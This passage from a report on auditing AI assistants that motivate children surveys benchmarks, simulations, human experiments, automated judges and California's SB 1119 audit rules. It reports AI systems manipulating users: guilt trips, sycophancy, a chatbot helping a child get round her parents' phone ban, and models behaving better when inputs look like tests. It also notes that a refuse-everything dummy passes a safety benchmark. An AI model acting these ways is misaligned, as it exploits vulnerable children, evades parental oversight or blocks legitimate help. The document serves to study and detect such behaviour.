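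A reward signal can also override a written rule. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A company that wants its model to follow a rule against using guilt has to make sure that breaking the rule lowers the model's reward by more than the extra practice raises it.

Rules for a language model also cover only what that model does. If separate software schedules a reminder for Sunday evening, the model can follow every rule and write an honest reminder without any information about why it is sent then.

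## How to audit an assistant that motivates children

Anyone who reads only the messages would find nothing wrong with that honest Sunday reminder. To learn why the assistant sent it at that time, an auditor needs records that usually only the company has.

### What an auditor needs to see

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The messages | Whether the assistant acts sad when she leaves |
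| The notes about her that the software used for each message | Whether it brought up Lena because of her dread |
| The rule that chooses sending times | Whether it picked Sunday evening because she gives in then |
| The training objective, and the measure the company uses to choose between versions | Whether the stickers are there to help her practise or to bring her back to the app |
| What happened afterwards | Whether she still practises, and still likes it, without the prompts |

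The company may not have all of these records. If it built its violin app on another company's language model, it can show an auditor its scheduling software and its notes on the girl, but not how the other company trained the model, so the auditor would have to ask both companies. An auditor who can't get the records can still test how the assistant behaves, as most published work does.

### Benchmarks

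A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. *DarkBench* (2025) has 660 prompts that test for manipulative design, such as flattery and attempts to hold on to users. According to *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), 48% of the replies from 14 models contained at least one manipulative pattern. *DarkBench* isn't specifically about children, and it acknowledges that its choice of patterns may reflect its creators' biases.

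*MinorBench* grew out of a case study of a chatbot in a middle school. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe or inappropriate questions from children, and the six models in the original study differed substantially. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes two other early benchmarks. Safe-Child-LLM distinguishes ages 7 to 12 from 13 to 17, but its 200 prompts come from collections designed around adults. SproutBench adds risks such as emotional dependency and loss of privacy.

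CAREBench has 500 prompts in twelve areas. Of the seven models tested, Claude Fable 5 failed on the fewest prompts (2.3%) and GPT-5.4 on the most (58.0%). These totals are of little use for judging a violin assistant, because in eight of the areas the user is someone trying to harm a child. The area closest to the sad goodbye is emotional dependency, where Claude Fable 5 failed on 17% of prompts and GPT-5.5 on 44%. In one of these prompts, a child whose parents had taken her phone away begged the chatbot not to leave. Kimi K2 listed other devices she could use to reach it and added, "I'll be waiting every single time."

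CAREBench can't show whether an assistant motivates children well. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues checked their scoring with a dummy model that answered everything with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request", the model passed 99.9% of the time. They recommend running CAREBench alongside tests that penalise needless refusals. An auditor of the violin assistant would also need prompts for which encouragement is the right reply.

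Apps can behave differently from the models inside them. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from the child-safety testing project KORA, used a language model to play a child and chat with 11 apps in their default settings. It graded 47% of the 1,144 conversations as failures. One app played along when a simulated teenager skipped sports practice to keep talking to it. The apps' settings and policies looked safer than their conversations, so an auditor who reads only the documentation may overestimate their safety.

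KORA used only four conversations per app for each of its 26 risks. An app that fails in one conversation out of ten would pass all four about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The overall percentage is therefore much more reliable than an app's result on any one risk.

### Thirty simulated days

None of the scores above come from an assistant with weeks of notes on a child. These tests can detect the praise and the sad goodbye, but they are unlikely to detect the comparison and can't detect the timed prompt.

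One test does include memory over many days. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play users aged 3 to 29 for 30 days each, with up to seven exchanges a day. Each night, software summarised the day, and the next morning it gave the AI companion the three most relevant memories. The simulated users' traits, such as separation anxiety, also changed. The software tracked each trait on a scale from 0 to 1 and could move it by at most 0.2 a day. Another model scored the companion's safety each day from 0 to 4.

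The researchers ran 432 of these simulated relationships with six models. Their main conclusion is that short tests overestimate safety, because many companions started well and got worse. By day 30, the running average was below the first day's score in 57% of the trials with GPT-5 and 44% of those with GPT-4o. But this measure probably exaggerates the decline. If scores only varied at random from day to day, roughly half of the trials would still end up below their first day's score. And if a trial starts with a perfect 4, a single lower score keeps its running average below 4 for the rest of the trial.

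The average scores are more useful. For users aged 7 to 13, the models averaged about 3.17 out of 4, but only 2.47 on supporting a child's learning without doing the work for her, which a violin assistant needs to do well. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) adds evidence that replies can get worse as a chat goes on. It simulated follow-up questions from children aged 7 to 11 and found that quality fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale.

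Even the 30-day test would not detect the timed prompt. The test's memories record only what the user said and did, with no guesses about motives, and the simulated child speaks first in every exchange, so the companion never chooses when to send a message.

*RealCompanion* (2026), which releases months of messages that ten people sent to an AI companion, points out that memory benchmarks built from questions don't test whether the model should have used a memory at all. An assistant that remembered the girl's dread of falling behind Lena would score well on such a benchmark, even if it should not have brought that dread up. *RealCompanion* also cites a benchmark on which all 25 models tended to rely on a user's old preference after it had changed. An assistant with that fault might keep pushing the girl towards a concert she no longer wants to play in.

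### Experiments with people

A simulated child can't show whether a real one would give in. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest relevant experiments, nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, rated it again and decided whether to commit money or commit to an action.

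The model always had a covert goal. In one condition it was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, while in another it was given no tactics and told not to deceive. A control group instead read cards that were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what conversation adds to slanted information. The studies don't show how often the model would try to manipulate people without being given a covert goal.

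The researchers distinguish *propensity*, how often the model uses manipulative tactics, from *efficacy*, how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. The model could use such tactics and could change beliefs and behaviour, but propensity didn't consistently predict efficacy. Suppose one violin assistant mentions Lena every day and the girl soon stops caring, while another sends one prompt each Sunday and succeeds 80% of the time. An auditor who only counts tactics would rank the first assistant as worse, even though the second has more effect.

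A large efficacy result also isn't proof of manipulation, because a person may change their belief when the model gives a good reason. An auditor therefore needs both measures. The results also differed between topics and countries, so a model that seems harmless when adults in one country ask about investments could still manipulate an 11-year-old when it talks to her about her practice.

Researchers could hardly repeat these studies with children. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, so they used low stakes and debriefed everyone afterwards. A debriefing may not undo the effect on a child who has come to believe that a chatbot is lonely.

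### Automated judges and warnings

Since people can't read millions of messages, auditors will probably use language models to look for manipulation. On some questions, these models do about as well as people. In CAREBench, a panel of three models agreed with parents slightly more than parents agreed with each other (0.55 versus 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Both scores show only moderate agreement, because parents often disagree about borderline replies.

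Human coders also miss things. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mixed 11 scripted turns in which a chatbot claimed a human memory or sensation with other turns. One coder noticed nine of the 11, and the other noticed eight.

A judge that recognises a tactic still can't tell how well it works. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 British and American adults asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example about loneliness or investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, which was harmful for some people and benign for others. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods of detecting manipulation and persuasion, and the scores didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved.

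When language models were asked to predict the change in belief directly, their predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real change, accounting for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models regularly predicted too much change and others too little. An auditor could use such predictions to choose which conversations to examine first, but not to decide that a particular child was unharmed. A judge that reliably detects guilt trips is still useful, because a guilt trip is manipulative even if it doesn't change what the child believes.

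The chat interface could also show the user a judge's findings during the conversation. DISARM, the warning interface by Smith and colleagues, cut the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. It put labels directly beneath suspicious messages. In early interviews, people read those labels but mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat. A label for the violinist might read, "This message uses your worry about Lena."

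Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how false alarms affect users. A child who sees a warning under an honest reminder might stop trusting good advice, or stop reading the warnings. The company that makes the assistant would probably also run the detector, and that company has an interest in keeping warnings rare.

### Changing one thing at a time

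A *paired test* gives the assistant the same task twice with one difference. Several child-safety tests already do this with age. Arif and colleagues asked 13 models the same questions with and without an instruction saying that the user was a child aged 7 to 11. The instruction raised scores by an average of 1.67 points on a five-point scale. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that all 32 models in KORA's tests did better when told they were talking to a child, by 26 points on average. So knowing more about a user can make a model safer.

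The same method would work for a child model. An auditor could ask the violin assistant to get an invented girl to practise, once with full notes on her and once with only her goal and the bar she finds hard. The auditor could repeat this for 200 invented children and have a judge check the responses for appeals to fear that have nothing to do with the music.

| Where the judge finds such an appeal | Children |
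|---|---|
| In both messages | 4 |
| Only with full notes | 26 |
| Only with limited notes | 2 |
| In neither | 168 |

If the full notes made no difference, a split as uneven as 26 to 2 would come up by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. The auditor could then change the notes so that the girl fears disappointing her grandmother instead of falling behind Lena. If the messages switch from mentioning Lena to mentioning the grandmother, the assistant is picking whatever frightens the child.

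A difference between the two messages isn't always a fault, so somebody has to look at what changed. The clapping pattern, for example, would also appear only with fuller notes, and it helps her. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) warns that remembered details can deepen an emotional bond. This can happen without changing any one sentence much, so a test of a few messages won't detect it.

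The auditor could have the girl say she wants to stop, once after a good day and once after a miserable one, and compare the replies. A decent assistant would be at least as willing to let her stop after the miserable day. The replies should still differ, because a sad child needs a different answer from a cheerful one.

The scheduling software needs its own test. An auditor could feed it invented records in which one child gives in on Sundays, another on Wednesdays and a third at no particular time. If the software moves its prompts to the evening when a child usually gives in, even when she has asked for a different time, the auditor has found the timing rule without reading any real conversations. This test requires access to the software, but it is probably the easiest way to catch prompts timed like this.

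An assistant may behave better when its input looks like a test than it does with real children, so auditors should make invented records as realistic as possible and compare the results with real messages.

### Taking the prompts away

Paired tests can't show what months of messages do to a child. A *withdrawal test* removes the assistant, or only its prompts, to see whether the child's behaviour and interest last without them. An auditor could recruit 200 families who have used the violin assistant for at least two months and switch off the practice prompts for a random half of them, while still letting the assistant answer questions. After four weeks, the auditor would use a log kept outside the app to compare how much the children in each group practise and how they feel about it.

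| Practice without prompts | What the girl reports | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | She likes playing | She no longer needs the prompts |
| Lower | She likes playing but forgets | The prompts worked like an alarm clock |
| About the same | She feels guilty if she misses a day | The effect of earlier pressure may have lasted |
| Lower | She is relieved | She was probably practising because of pressure |

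None of these results proves or rules out manipulation. A girl may feel guilty because of her mother, and most children feel relieved when any obligation ends. But if the relieved children mostly had assistants that mentioned other children, the auditor would have good reason to look at the messages containing those mentions.

Removing prompts is a mild intervention that any family could try at home. Removing the whole assistant is riskier, since an attached child might feel she has lost a friend. A child who confides in the assistant about being unhappy should take part only if an adult is ready to help. An independent ethics board should approve the study, parents should give permission, and the children should agree too. Researchers should tell each child beforehand what will stop and for how long, and restore the prompts if she asks. Some children will practise more because they know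 about the study, but that is better than deceiving them in a study of manipulation.

Auditors can study the messages a company already sends, and changes that happen anyway, instead of assigning children to receive guilt-tripping messages. For example, a California rule that notifications must be off by default takes effect in July 2027, and researchers could compare new users there with new users elsewhere. The state's limits on memory and session length start on the same day, so the effects of these rules would be hard to separate.

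### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the assistant says something manipulative in 1 conversation out of 1,000. An auditor who reads *n* randomly chosen conversations has a 0.999ⁿ chance of finding no example. That chance is about 5% when *n* is 3,000, so an auditor who reads 3,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Now suppose the fault happens at the same rate but only with the 2% of children who are vulnerable, like the simulated users a model learned to single out in training. Across all children, it appears in 1 conversation out of 50,000, so the auditor needs about 150,000 random conversations for the same 95% chance. If the auditor could find the vulnerable children first, 3,000 of their conversations would be enough.

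These figures assume that the judge misses nothing. With a judge as good as the weaker coder in *AI Watchdog*, who noticed 8 of 11 scripted turns, the audit would need about 4,100 conversations instead of 3,000. False alarms are a bigger burden. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of 150,000 conversations, the auditor gets about 1,500 false alarms and, on average, three real cases.

The conversations also have to come from enough different children. If 3,000 conversations come from only 30 children, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 is vulnerable. A sample needs about 150 children to have a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable child.

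The company's own child model may be the best way to find the vulnerable children, which is awkward for an auditor. The auditor could ask the company to rank children by how strongly the prompts affect them, then sample heavily from those most affected. Selecting only visibly distressed children would be a mistake. When simulated teenagers tested the limits of intimacy with a companion, all six models in the 30-day study did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with highly vulnerable ones, perhaps because obvious distress triggers stronger safeguards.

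### Reading children's conversations

A sample of 150,000 conversations would include a lot that children have told nobody else. Removing names doesn't protect their privacy, since a girl who mentions her concert, her teacher and Lena is easy for anyone at her school to identify. But without data on real use, outsiders have to take the company's word for what happens. Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised usage data because only they can currently see how children's reliance on AI develops.

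Auditors could ask families to donate their records, as adults did in the study of ChatGPT's memories, but the families who agree may be the ones with the least to worry about. Routine checks would work better if the auditor's software ran on the company's computers and sent out only counts and flagged passages. A person would read a conversation only after the software flagged it, and wouldn't share it with the child's parents unless the child was in danger.

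Auditors can do much of their work without reading conversations. For every prompt, the company could save a short record of which notes the software used and why it chose that time. The record for the timed prompt might read "Sunday 19:00, highest predicted acceptance," and an auditor would learn more from it about why the software chose that time than from a year of the girl's chats.

Even keeping this record conflicts with collecting less about her, because it shows when she is easiest to persuade. The company could keep such records for a few months in a form that the assistant can't read, then delete everything except the totals. This would make it harder to investigate a complaint made years later, but that seems better than permanently storing a list of a child's weak moments.

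### California's audits

California will require independent child safety audits under SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. In the text published by CalMatters, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must complete its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and further audits every two years. The company must also complete an audit before it releases a major change that it has assessed as increasing the risk to children.

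The law contains two versions of section 21814, which covers audits. The second version applies if AB 1405, a separate bill about AI auditors, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill became law on 9 September 2026, so the second version should apply.

Both versions have the same dates, auditor access and publication rules. But only the first sets detailed rules on the auditor's independence, requires the report to describe the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and makes the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version omits these requirements, presumably because AB 1405 has its own standards. Under AB 1405, auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029, may not have financial ties that would impair their independence, and may not negotiate for a job with a company they are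 auditing. Registration becomes compulsory only on the day of the first deadline, so some of the first audits might take place before those standards apply.

The auditor may see "all documentation reasonably necessary", though the company can require that this happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The report must cover the company's policies, its internal controls, any material violations, and the tests it ran on its safeguards. It must also cover compliance with the limits on using children's personal information, which gives the auditor grounds to ask what the software does with a record of when the girl gives in. But the law doesn't require the auditor to run paired tests, read real conversations or find out how children fare without the prompts. Depending on how thorough the auditor is, the audit could include some of this or be mostly a check of paperwork.

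The public will see little of the audit's results. The company must post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days of receiving the report, and send the attorney general a summary of the findings within 30 business days. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, the company may redact trade secrets, and the report then stays confidential. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes state standards for auditors and a process for qualified researchers, but neither is in the enacted law. Outside researchers will therefore have trouble checking the quality of the audits.

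An auditor's independence also depends partly on who pays. Under SB 1119, the company hires its own auditor. Nonprofit evaluators face a similar problem. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* discloses that the makers of some products its institute tests also help fund the institute, which says it has complete editorial independence. Such funding doesn't make a result wrong, but it is a good reason to publish the prompts and scoring so that others can repeat the test.

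Companies with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audits until 2032. A small company that sells one violin app would probably not need an audit until the girl is at least 16.
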